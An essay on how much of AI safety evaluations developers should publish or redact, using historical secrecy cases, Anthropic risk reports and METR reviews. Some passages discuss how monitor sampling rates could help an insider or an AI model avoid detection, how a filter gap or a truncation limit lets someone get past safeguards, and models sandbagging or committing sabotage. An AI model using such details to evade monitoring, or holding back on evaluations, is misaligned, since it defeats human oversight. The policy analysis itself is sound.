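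Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describe three ways to recover the Megamos Crypto chip's secret key. They had extracted the cipher from the software of the Tango Programmer, a car-key programming device that anyone could buy for about €1,000. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Communications of the ACM (2013) reports that the manufacturer reacted slowly and that Volkswagen, which had put the chip in millions of cars, did not learn of the paper until May.

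Volkswagen asked the researchers to redact the paper and, when they refused, took them to the High Court in London. According to the judgment quoted in Cybergibbons' *Reverse engineering Megamos Crypto?*, Volkswagen wanted to remove the whole cipher and the attack that exploited the cipher's weakness. The other two attacks, which relied on badly chosen keys and on the way the chip updates its key, were not in dispute. On June 25 the judge granted a temporary injunction. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* reports that the judge weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" and gave priority to security.

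The paper finally came out in August 2015 with one sentence missing. It prints the cipher's five components and the rules for updating them, but replaces the function that turns 20 of the cipher's bits into each bit of the answer with a note that the omission is deliberate. Verdult told Bloomberg that removing the sentence made the attack much harder to recreate (Cluley, 2015, *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*).

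A cryptographer can still check the paper's main argument from the parts it prints, because the argument doesn't depend on exactly how the missing function works. A 96-bit key should force an attacker to try up to 2⁹⁶ possibilities, but the cipher's internal state holds only 56 bits, so searching the states instead means about a trillion times fewer possibilities. Imitating a car key does require the missing function, because nobody can calculate the answer the car expects without it.

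So the sensitive part was far smaller than the part Volkswagen asked the court to suppress. The two-year delay may explain some of the difference, since it gave carmakers time to respond, and a cut that was enough in 2015 might not have been enough in 2013. The cut also did little to stop well-funded criminals, who could extract the function from the same software or pay a laboratory about €50,000 to work it out from the chip.

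People who understood the cipher were best placed to find the smallest cut needed, but the judge had to rule within weeks on a request to remove much more. In a critique quoted by Barnold Law (2013), Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson suspected that nobody had managed to explain the technical facts properly in that time. They also pointed out that the judge had accepted that others could obtain the cipher by reasonably accessible means. An AI developer that objects to a whole chapter the day before publication puts the release reviewer in much the same position.

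The published paper's abstract still promises the cipher "in full detail", so someone who reads only the abstract will not know that anything is missing. A redaction statement has to accompany the affected claim wherever it appears.

### The toxin that antitoxin could stop

Leaving the gene sequence out of the 2013 papers on the new botulinum toxin, "type H", was the easiest of the three cuts to make, because a paper can describe a toxin without printing its sequence.

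But the sequence was important evidence about the claim that made the toxin seem so dangerous, that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Other laboratories later found that the toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling known types A and F, and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely. If more specialists had seen the sequence at the start, someone would probably have noticed the resemblance and questioned the claim sooner.

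The secrecy therefore made the mistake that justified it harder to discover, since only people with the sequence or the organism could judge how sensitive the sequence was. Lewis and colleagues think that the worst likely use of the toxin was a terrorist attack, not a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure may have been better on balance.

The journal did at least give a reason that others could test. It said that no antitoxin exists, so evidence of one would remove the case for withholding the sequence. Release reviewers could likewise record, for example, that they withheld a prompt because it still worked on the current version of the model, rather than just calling it "sensitive", which nobody can test. Someone could then rerun the prompt in three months and publish it if it fails.

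### Two reporting standards from 2025

AI developers and researchers have begun to set out in advance how much of an evaluation to publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests that developers describe in the safety reports accompanying new models. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade published reports.

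Many reports contain too little information for a third party to vouch for the quality of the test. STREAM addresses this problem by starting from what readers need. A developer that followed it would publish much more than a score.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides information from biological evaluations into three tiers based on the danger of sharing it. Some information is shared with the public, some only within trusted networks of experts, and some is kept private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence in the effects of doing so.

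That rule reverses the biosecurity board's presumption. In 2012 the board favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A doubtful passage would usually be published under the board's rule but would stay in the narrower tier under the Forum's. The Forum's caution makes sense for a protocol that might help someone make a pathogen. Applied strictly to a failure rate, though, it would let a developer withhold an embarrassing number because it was unsure whether the number was safe to publish. The tiers also reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, the companies that the published results would embarrass.

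The two documents are compatible, since a developer can follow a checklist of what readers need within limits on what is safe to publish. When a STREAM criterion calls for a detail that the Forum's rule would keep from the public, the developer can give the detail to a trusted expert and tell readers that it has done so.

There is little evidence on how well developers comply with either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports on leading models from the spring of 2025. All three predate the standard, so the comparison provides a baseline but cannot show whether STREAM changed anyone's behaviour. McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and expected to revise it as the science of evaluation matured. By the end of July 2025, the Forum had issued two more briefs on AI and biology, one on safety thresholds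 and one on preventing misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no revised version of the tiers as of October 2025.

### Ways to publish part of a method

A reviewer has several options between printing a passage and deleting it.

A report can paraphrase a prompt by describing what it did instead of quoting it. For example, the report might explain that the tester spread a request over several messages, and leave out the messages. This removes most of the uplift if the exact wording was the hard part, but not if the hard part was the idea, since even a careful paraphrase reveals it.

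Publishing a range instead of an exact value suits commercial secrets, such as the amount of computing behind a test, and technical settings that an attacker would have to get right, such as the level of suspicion at which a monitor raises an alarm. But a range can mislead readers if it spans a threshold. If a model scored 52% and the developer's threshold is 50%, a published range of "40% to 60%" hides the fact readers most need, which is that the score exceeded the threshold. An evaluator can avoid this by starting the range at the threshold and publishing "50% to 60%".

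Naming a class of method tells readers what kind of effort produced a result. "We fine-tuned the model on biology papers" describes a much more serious test than "we rephrased the questions", and neither sentence gives enough detail to repeat the test. The fewer methods the class contains, the easier it is to guess which one was used, and if specialists know of only one, naming the class reveals it.

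A private annex gives the full account to a few qualified readers, who then publish their verdict. Developers already do something close to this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several share many details with particular outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. MLCommons shares its jailbreak evidence only with auditors and trusted researchers. An annex would also have given the biosecurity board the controlled sharing it wanted.

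The botulinum case suggests that reading an annex may not be enough. Other laboratories corrected the error because they had the organism and could run their own tests. Readers of an AI annex should likewise be able to run the prompts on the model. The public report should name these readers, describe what they saw and tried, and include any disagreements.

While the injunction prevented them from publishing their paper, Verdult and colleagues also posted its cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to a long document. When the researchers release the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the original.

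Evaluators could publish a hash of an unredacted report. If a parliamentary committee obtained the full text a year later, its staff could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had softened it. A hash doesn't show that the report is right, and it protects a short secret poorly. Someone who knows that the secret is a percentage can hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The evaluator should hash the whole document, or add a long random string to the secret before hashing it.

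### How much method a reader needs

All of these techniques make it somewhat harder for readers to check the result, which matters most when the result is reassuring. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model could not help with a dangerous step in virology, and describes the method only as "extensive state-of-the-art elicitation". That phrase could describe a month's work by specialists who fine-tuned the model or an afternoon with a plain prompt, so readers can't tell whether the missing detail would reveal something dangerous or just a weak test.

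An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A strong test would find the ability in 90% of the models that have it, and a weak test in only 20%. Neither test raises false alarms. If the model passes the strong test, readers should lower their estimate to about 2%. If it passes the weak test, they should lower it only to about 17%. Readers who don't know which test the evaluator ran, and think both equally likely, should lower it to about 10%.

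Readers who can't see the method will overrate a weak test and underrate a strong one. This gives a developer that paid for thorough testing a selfish reason to describe it, and one that didn't a selfish reason to call its methods sensitive.

Readers can usually judge the strength of a test without being able to repeat it, because they mostly need to know how much effort the evaluator made and what kind. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will almost always fail if the evaluator tries only once. The chance of at least one success rises to 23% with five attempts and 64% with twenty. Readers who know that the evaluator tried only once can give the failure less weight, and the number of attempts tells an attacker nothing beyond common sense.

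A biological evaluation could divide its method between the public and an annex roughly like this:

| Part of the method | Public report | Private annex |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version tested and which safeguards were active | How the evaluator gained access to it |
| Prompts | Kind of prompting and number of versions tried | Exact wording |
| Tools | General type, such as web search | Code and settings |
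| Fine-tuning | Whether there was any, and roughly how much | Training data |
| Attempts | Number per question and how the evaluator chose the final answer | Full transcripts |
| Testers | Expertise and hours spent | Working notes |
| Questions | Broad subject, number and how well specialists scored | Questions and correct answers |

The line about safeguards matters because a model that can answer the questions still scores zero if it refuses them all. A reader who takes that zero as evidence of inability will underestimate what the model can do once someone gets past the refusals.

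Hours and attempts measure only the quantity of testing, and a team can spend a hundred hours on bad prompts. To check for this, the evaluator can run the same setup on harmless problems that need similar skills. If the model does well on those and badly on the dangerous ones, clumsy elicitation is a less likely explanation for the low scores, though the model may be holding back. It also helps to report whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. A score that rose from 23% to 64% between the fifth attempt and the twentieth suggests that they stopped too soon.

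Alarming results need less detail about the method than reassuring ones, because poor elicitation can hide a model's capability but can't easily exaggerate it. If a model correctly answered a hard problem, someone who reads the annex can check the answer and confirm that the model had not seen it before. Readers can then believe the finding while knowing very little about the prompt.

A method that failed to get anything dangerous out of a model is usually much less useful to attackers than one that produced an alarming result, and readers need to see the failed method to judge a reassuring result. When a developer wants to publish a reassuring result but withhold the method as a security risk, the reviewer should therefore ask what an attacker would do with a method that didn't work.

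That question has some good answers. The same recipe might succeed on a more capable model next year, or might already work on a rival's model. It might have come close enough to succeeding that a specialist could do the rest. A reviewer who accepts one of these answers can keep the recipe in the annex and still publish the amounts.

If the developer refuses to publish even the amount of effort that went into testing, the evaluator should weaken the conclusion to fit the evidence readers have. For example, the evaluator should replace "The model cannot do this" with "our testers did not get the model to do this", and note that readers cannot tell how hard the testers tried.

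## When an overall result itself raises risk

Most overall results, such as 12 failures in 200 trials, give an attacker very little help. But a developer can sometimes truthfully object that an overall result shows something is possible, directs attackers to a target, fills a gap in what they already know, or describes a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. A developer that only wants to avoid embarrassment can easily make the same objections, because none of them requires it to identify a specific dangerous detail.

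### The news that an atomic bomb had worked

On August 6, 1945, the White House announced that the weapon that had destroyed Hiroshima was an atomic bomb. Until that morning, according to Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, even the American government's interest in such a weapon had been Top Secret. The announcement contained no design, but any government that read it now knew that a bomb was possible and no longer had to gamble on it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, counts Hiroshima as the first "declassification" of atomic information. Nagasaki was the second, because it revealed that plutonium would work too.

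The third came days later, when the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had argued in a letter of September 1944, which the Department of Energy quotes, that releasing information would be essential once the weapons had been used. Smyth and Richard Tolman, an adviser to the head of the project, wrote rules for what the report could include. Quist reproduces them, and they come to this:

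1. The information was important for understanding the project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it from what they knew "combined with the knowledge" that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

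The rule about guessing takes account of what people could already infer from the overall result. Once everyone knew that the bomb worked, withholding facts that were easy to infer from that would have achieved little. An AI release reviewer can likewise decide first whether the overall result will be public, then judge each detail by whether a specialist who knows the result could infer it.

The rules were unusually concrete but still left room for disagreement. Quist explains that information had to meet at least one requirement under each of the three headings. But the rules as he quotes them join the last two headings with "or", so on a literal reading, information had to qualify under only one of those two. The two readings give different results for a fact that outsiders could guess but could not confirm in a college laboratory.

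Other countries found the report useful. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a translation. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, later called its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because nothing matters more in a broad research effort than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought publishing it had been wise on balance, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks.

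### When the same argument applies to AI

Proof that something is possible matters when it changes someone's decision about whether to try. Suppose a group thinks an approach has a 5% chance of working. If it values success at 100 and the effort of an attempt at 10, the expected benefit is 5, so the group won't try. News that the approach has worked elsewhere might raise its estimate to 50% and the expected benefit to 50, which would justify an attempt. But if several laboratories have already reported the same ability, the group may have already put the chance at 90%, and it would have tried without the news.

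Most conclusions about what frontier models can do are now of this familiar kind. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An evaluator who reached a similar conclusion about a comparable model would add almost nothing to what attackers can already read.

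The risk also depends on who could act on the news. In 1945 the important readers were governments that could afford to build an atomic bomb. A terrorist group that learns what an unreleased AI model can do still can't access that model or train its own. The news might encourage a rival laboratory, but that is mainly a matter of commercial secrecy.

The argument is stronger when a result is the first of its kind and readers can use it without further help. Suppose an evaluator finds that a small model, which anyone can download and run on a laptop, can guide a novice through a dangerous step that specialists thought only a frontier model could explain. An attacker who reads that finding learns which kind of model to use. Similarly, if the evaluator names a route to a weapon that specialists had dismissed as unworkable, an attacker learns which route to try. In both cases the evaluator can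 usually publish a vaguer version that leaves out the kind of model or the route, such as "the model gave useful help with a task that specialists find hard".

### Pointing attackers at the weakest model

A comparison of safeguards can show attackers which model's safeguards fail most often. Suppose an evaluator tests five models and finds failure rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30% per attempt. An attacker who picks a model at random for each attempt would need about ten attempts on average to succeed, while one who has read the results could target the weakest model and need between three and four.

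The table has therefore saved the attacker six or seven attempts. If an attempt takes a minute, this hardly matters, and a persistent attacker would soon have found the weakest model anyway. The saving matters more if the developer bans people after one or two failures, or if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work to check. It is close to zero if people on online forums have already named the same model.

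The developer of the weakest model has the most embarrassment to avoid and also the best security argument against being named. The evaluator can address the security concern by publishing the range of failure rates, telling the developer privately that its model did worst, and naming the model publicly after it is fixed. Until then, the evaluator should not name the four models that did better, because readers could identify the fifth by elimination.

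This arrangement doesn't work when people have already downloaded the weak model, because a fix won't reach their copies. Attackers will probably discover the weakness eventually, while a school or hospital that uses the model may never hear of it. An indefinite delay would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

Redactions can also attract attention. After the first printing of Smyth's report, the army removed a sentence alluding to a "poisoning" effect that fission products can have on a reactor. The Soviet translators noticed that the later edition lacked the sentence, which made its importance clearer to them.

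Anthropic handled a similar problem more carefully in its August 2026 report. It listed ten controls that protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and redacted caveats about six of them. It did not identify the six, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers learn the unflattering overall result that most of the controls have some limitation, but a potential thief does not learn which ones.

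### Harmless pieces that add up to a secret

In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had compiled the information from public sources, but the Department of Energy argued that the article was still secret. The court granted a temporary injunction, but the government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

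The "mosaic" or "compilation" theory, as American officials call it, is the idea that harmless pieces of information can form a sensitive whole. Cyr and Reyes (2005), then senior officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants in the United States, explain how it works in law in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*. The executive order on classification then in force let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the ordinary standards for classification and that the separate items did not already reveal.

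Courts have accepted the theory for several kinds of ordinary-looking data. Cyr and Reyes list a 2003 case about cargo inspections at seaports, where the figures could have helped people evade the law when combined with other known data. In a 1980 case about commercial secrecy rather than security, someone could have combined a company's sales to its subsidiary with other available information to work out its production costs. The closest parallel to an AI evaluation is another 2003 case, in which the court let the government withhold overall statistics on intelligence collection because hostile governments could have used them to judge the FBI's counterintelligence capabilities.

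The theory can be used to justify withholding anything. Every sentence fits into some larger picture, and nobody knows exactly which other pieces an adversary holds, so an outsider can never prove that a given sentence is safe. In one decision that Cyr and Reyes cite, for example, the court upheld the withholding of information so intertwined with sensitive matters that it would tend to reveal them, even though its sensitivity "may not be readily apparent in isolation".

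Cyr and Reyes describe two limits. Agencies do not typically use the theory to withhold information readily available to the public, particularly online, and they use it "sparingly". The first limit is a real constraint, since withholding a public fact protects nothing, but the second describes officials' habits, which can change. Broad secrecy can also silence legitimate criticism. The Center for Effective Government raised this objection in *Nuclear Commission Expands Secrecy Provisions* when the NRC proposed to protect information about its "design basis threat", the profile of attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to repel. Public interest groups had been arguing that the NRC was not using that profile well enough to improve security.

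The executive order's wording suggests a way to limit the theory. A developer who relies on it should have to name the other pieces of information, explain where an attacker would find them, and state what the combination would reveal. If the developer cannot do this for a confidential reviewer, it is only guessing that the combination would reveal anything.

Anthropic published the share of internal AI traffic that its monitors check, which for one category was 0.2%. An outsider would learn only that the number is embarrassingly low, but an insider who knew which traffic fell into that category could use it to estimate the chance of being checked. If the monitor picks exchanges independently at random, someone could make almost 350 exchanges before the chance that it had checked at least one reached 50%. That estimate would be useful to an employee planning sabotage, and might be useful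 to an AI model trying to avoid detection.

Anthropic published the percentages anyway. It withheld the specific weaknesses that would let someone disable the monitoring, according to the commentary, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The concern about training data suggests that the company was worried about future AI models as well as people. This division seems sensible, because readers need the percentages to judge how much of the traffic Anthropic watches, and they can do that without instructions for switching the monitor off.

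### A filter that was off for eleven months

Publishing some overall results is dangerous only for a while. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

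The contractors' employers had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker in its risk categories. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic therefore had to go back to the stored transcripts. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message that a person had sent, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

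| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts by testers to draw out dangerous answers | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 of the testers' transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is only partly reassuring, because the average was about 2,700 exchanges per person. An attacker could have spread a project over many short conversations, and the search might have flagged none of them.

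The disclosure was unflattering. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, had rated the risk as very low. The company corrected that rating to low and admitted that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) praises the company for voluntarily revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, but cautions that the company might have left out the worst.

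An overall result is as sensitive as detailed instructions when the rest of the method is obvious. Suppose an outside evaluator had found the gap in January 2026 and drafted the sentence "the filters against biological weapons do not run on contractor traffic". That sentence contains no prompt, code or transcript, but it would have given an attacker nearly everything needed to get past the filters, because the only remaining step was to get a job with a contractor. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker could probably have done this before April.

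By August, people could no longer use the same sentence to get past Anthropic's filters, though it was as embarrassing as it would have been in January. A reviewer who had classified it only once would have kept it secret on security grounds when it was merely damaging.

A risk remained after the repair because other developers also use contractors, and some may have left the same gap open. Anthropic said it published partly so that they would check. It is best to warn other developers privately, give them a short time to look, and then publish.

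### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports security failures

The NRC has spent more than twenty years adjusting how much the public may learn about security weaknesses at nuclear plants. Under its earlier practice, most information about plants' security performance was public, and the agency withheld only what specifically needed protection (NRC, 2008). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) recalled that even then, when the NRC was designing its present inspection system around 1999, there was considerable discussion of whether publishing security findings could tell saboteurs too much.

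After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became much more secretive. *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004) proposed guidance for withholding anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful to potential adversaries". In November 2004 the commissioners decided to stop releasing specific information about security findings. They relaxed the policy in April 2006. Smith (2006) reported in *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* that the NRC would publish the cover letter of each security inspection report. The letter would state whether inspectors had found problems and whether the plant had corrected them or taken steps to compensate, but would not describe the problems.

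That is still the practice, according to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*. The agency also publishes a summary that labels each plant's security findings either "Green" (very low significance) or "greater-than-Green", which covers White, Yellow and Red findings (low-to-moderate to high significance). A resident can learn that a plant has a security problem of more than very low significance, but not what the problem is or how serious it is.

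The NRC's latest annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, sent in June 2026, lists 162 inspections and 64 findings in 2025. None of the findings was greater-than-Green, although two violations were serious enough to lead to stronger enforcement. Inspectors also staged 33 mock attacks, in which a trained force tries to reach and "destroy" vital equipment. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A second, non-public document, which Congress also receives, contains the details of the findings and exercises.

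The NRC accepts some risk of directing attackers to the area where the industry has most trouble, since it reports that 41 of the 61 findings at power plants concerned cybersecurity. Its public report does not name the plants with those findings or the ones where the defence was ineffective. A developer that claims any failure rate is too dangerous to publish should have to explain why its safeguards need more secrecy than the defences of a nuclear reactor.

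However, all the ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to findings rated Green, so someone who checks only the colour cannot distinguish a plant that failed a mock attack from one with a trivial lapse. Anyone who writes coarse categories for an AI report should check which category the most important failures would fall into.

Readers who see only totals also depend heavily on whoever ran the tests. The NRC plans to involve plant operators more in designing and running the mock attacks, and after 2028 it expects to watch a single exercise that the operator conducts. A count of 30 effective defences will then be weaker evidence, even if the published table looks the same.

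Federal rules make much of this secrecy temporary. The current eCFR text of *Protection of Safeguards Information* protects the parts of inspection reports that disclose "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities". Once a plant has corrected a weakness, officials must assess whether they can disclose it, considering the effect on other plants with similar security systems. Anthropic's disclosure raised the same question about other developers. Schedules for shipments of nuclear material lose their protection 10 days after the last shipment in a series. Officials who remove protection from a document must also take care that readers cannot combine it with other public information to reconstruct a secret, a narrow use of the mosaic theory.

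The idea that sensitivity changes with time dates back to the early days of atomic secrecy. In November 1945, a committee under Tolman began drawing up criteria for releasing the bomb project's research. Quist reports that the committee expected the relative importance of these criteria to change as general knowledge, technology and the international situation changed. The following summer, four senior reviewers advised that nobody could keep "the facts of nature" secret for long. Safeguard weaknesses are even shorter-lived secrets, because a developer can repair many of them in days.

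### What a developer should have to show

A developer who claims that an overall result is security-sensitive should give the release reviewer four things in writing. The filter gap shows what these might have looked like in January 2026.

1. **A mechanism.** The developer should explain how knowing the result would help an attacker. Here, someone who learned that the filters were off for contractors could get past them by taking a contracting job. "This could be misused" would not be enough.
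2. **An actor.** The developer should describe the people who could use the result and do not already know it, such as someone with some training in biology who could pass a vendor's checks. If the claim depends on a mosaic, this is also where the developer should list the other pieces such a person would have.
3. **An end date.** The secrecy should end when the filters are running again, with a fixed date, perhaps 30 days away, for a fresh decision if they are not. Automatic publication on that date would be reckless if contractors could still reach an unfiltered model, but the developer should have to make its case again and explain the delay. A result with no foreseeable repair, such as a new route to a weapon, needs a regular review.
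4. **A coarser wording that the evaluator can publish now.** For example: "We found a serious gap in the company's safeguards against biological weapons, and we therefore rate the risk as low, not very low."

The less detailed sentence would have added a small risk, since attackers would have learned there was a gap to look for. But it would have corrected the February rating six months earlier without mentioning contractors. If the evaluator could not publish even that, it should at least have declined to endorse the rating.

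If the developer cannot explain how publishing the result would raise risk or who would exploit it, the reviewer should publish the result in full. If the developer can explain both but does not offer less specific wording, the evaluator should draft some and ask what an attacker would gain from it.

Anthropic may have skipped this last step for another part of its August report. It had one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft, and published the review. One criticism was that the company had fully redacted an incident among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have printed an abstracted version. The review came from the developer's own model and took 24 minutes, so it is weak evidence about what was safe to release. But Anthropic called the criticisms fair and still published the report without any version of the incident.

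## Tests a reviewer can apply, worked through on a sample report

When a developer explains in writing why a passage is dangerous, someone still has to judge the explanation. METR has done this publicly for at least two of Anthropic's own risk reports. Each time it had the full text, and it assessed Anthropic's cuts under the same four headings:

- Scope: how much Anthropic cut, and what kind of material.
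- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any cut mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

### How METR used the four criteria

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, which means acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed all the text redacted from the report to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

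METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. Anthropic had removed technical information about data filtering, training methods, the differences between model generations and the state of its internal research, and had marked each cut where it occurred. METR confirmed this publicly, so readers could be fairly sure the rest of the text was intact. Anthropic gave readers less information in its February 2026 risk report, where the contents list marks one appendix as redacted without even giving its title.

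Anthropic said it made the 2025 cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons and thought that publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

Some of the missing information did affect METR's conclusions. Anthropic had redacted part of its reasoning for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. METR recommended summarizing the redacted reasoning. Readers of the final version learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (the computing needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms) and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate and the details stayed secret, which METR considered appropriate.

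The added text helped only modestly. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, but not whether the increase was large or small. METR also wrote that it could not directly verify the estimate. Without the added text, though, readers might have thought that METR had based its view of Opus 4 on public test results alone.

The second set of cuts came from a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) counted five redactions, each with a footnote. Four footnotes gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason. METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, though it still called all four appropriately labelled. The fifth footnote cited public safety, and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

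Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, and the public safety footnote follows that description. The missing text presumably concerns how that control works, so METR's label is more accurate. Readers can see from it that the cut protects the company's own defences as well as the public.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside, but did not say which one. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it shared with METR only in private correspondence.

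Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can check whether METR dropped each criticism because Anthropic had fixed the problem. In October 2025, METR had given only the totals, which were 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms in an earlier draft and 3 significant and 9 minor in the published review.

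The four criteria describe a set of cuts well but would not settle an argument about a single passage. A reviewer who asks only whether disclosure "would impose costs" on a developer will include embarrassment. The word "legitimate" in the balance criterion is supposed to prevent this, but METR does not define it. Read literally, the materiality criterion covers evidence behind METR's disagreements but not hidden evidence that persuaded METR to agree. METR still reported the effective compute estimate, which the criterion does not cover on that reading.

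Anthropic's own redaction rule also gives it a reason to label a passage a misuse risk rather than commercial information. The company redacts text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk", or that reveals more commercial information than the public benefit justifies. Only the commercial half of the rule requires it to consider public benefit, so a passage is easier to remove as a misuse risk. A later report dropped the word "directly". That may have been ordinary editing, but the shorter wording would cover almost any fact about a safeguard, since almost any such fact increases the risk of misuse a little.

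### Five questions with yes or no answers

A reviewer who has to rule on one disputed passage can ask narrower questions:

1. **New ability.** Can the developer say who could do what with this passage that they cannot do now?
2. **Swap.** Would the developer have cut the same detail if the result had been favourable?
3. **Public record.** Is the detail already public?
4. **Rewording.** Can the evaluator reword the passage so that the conclusion survives?
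5. **End date.** Can the developer say when the sensitivity will end?

The swap test is an invention for this purpose. The other four turn existing principles or practices into questions.

The new-ability test takes the idea of uplift from Lewis and colleagues and reduces it to one person and one action. The person the developer names also determines the passage's category. If that person is an attacker, the passage is security-sensitive. If they work for a competitor, it contains a commercial secret. If the developer can name only customers who might leave or officials who might investigate, the passage is reputationally damaging.

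This test fails when the reviewer does not recognise how an attacker could use a detail. Suppose a draft mentions that a biology filter checks only the first 5,000 words of a conversation. A reviewer who knows little about filters may think this is a minor technical detail and answer no, while an attacker would see that a long enough introduction defeats the filter. At least one person answering needs to know how such systems fail.

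The swap test has the same aim as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which rules out redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable. A developer will seldom admit to that motive, so the reviewer should look at what it published when the news was good. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 document that an AI supervisor, which watches for harmful actions while Claude writes code, caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. If that figure fell to 70% next year, Anthropic couldn't easily claim that it had to be withheld for security. Anthropic would do fairly well on this test, because it also disclosed in the same document that staff who check Claude's commands are easily fooled by simple disguises.

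The reviewer can also ask one of the developer's employees who hasn't seen the score to read the passage with the number blanked out and decide whether to cut it. METR tried a similar check in 2025, when it asked to interview Anthropic staff who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions. It had managed only one interview when it published, so blind checks may be hard to arrange.

Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 shows why unequal treatment matters even when everyone acts in good faith. The company asked 16 people whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic for sending follow-up messages only to the five people whose answers implied higher risk, all of whom it ended up counting as negative. METR saw summaries of the messages and had no reason to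 think they put strong pressure on anyone. But a company that rechecks only unwelcome answers will correct mistakes in only one direction. A developer that examines only unfavourable passages for security risks will produce a similar bias.

The swap test can cast suspicion on a justified cut. A developer may publish a prompt that failed to defeat its safeguard but withhold one that succeeded. This fails the test, but the decision is right because only the successful prompt helps an attacker. A developer can also pass the test by hiding every failure rate, good or bad. Failing the test is therefore a reason to examine the developer's other claims more closely, but it is never enough by itself to justify publishing something dangerous.

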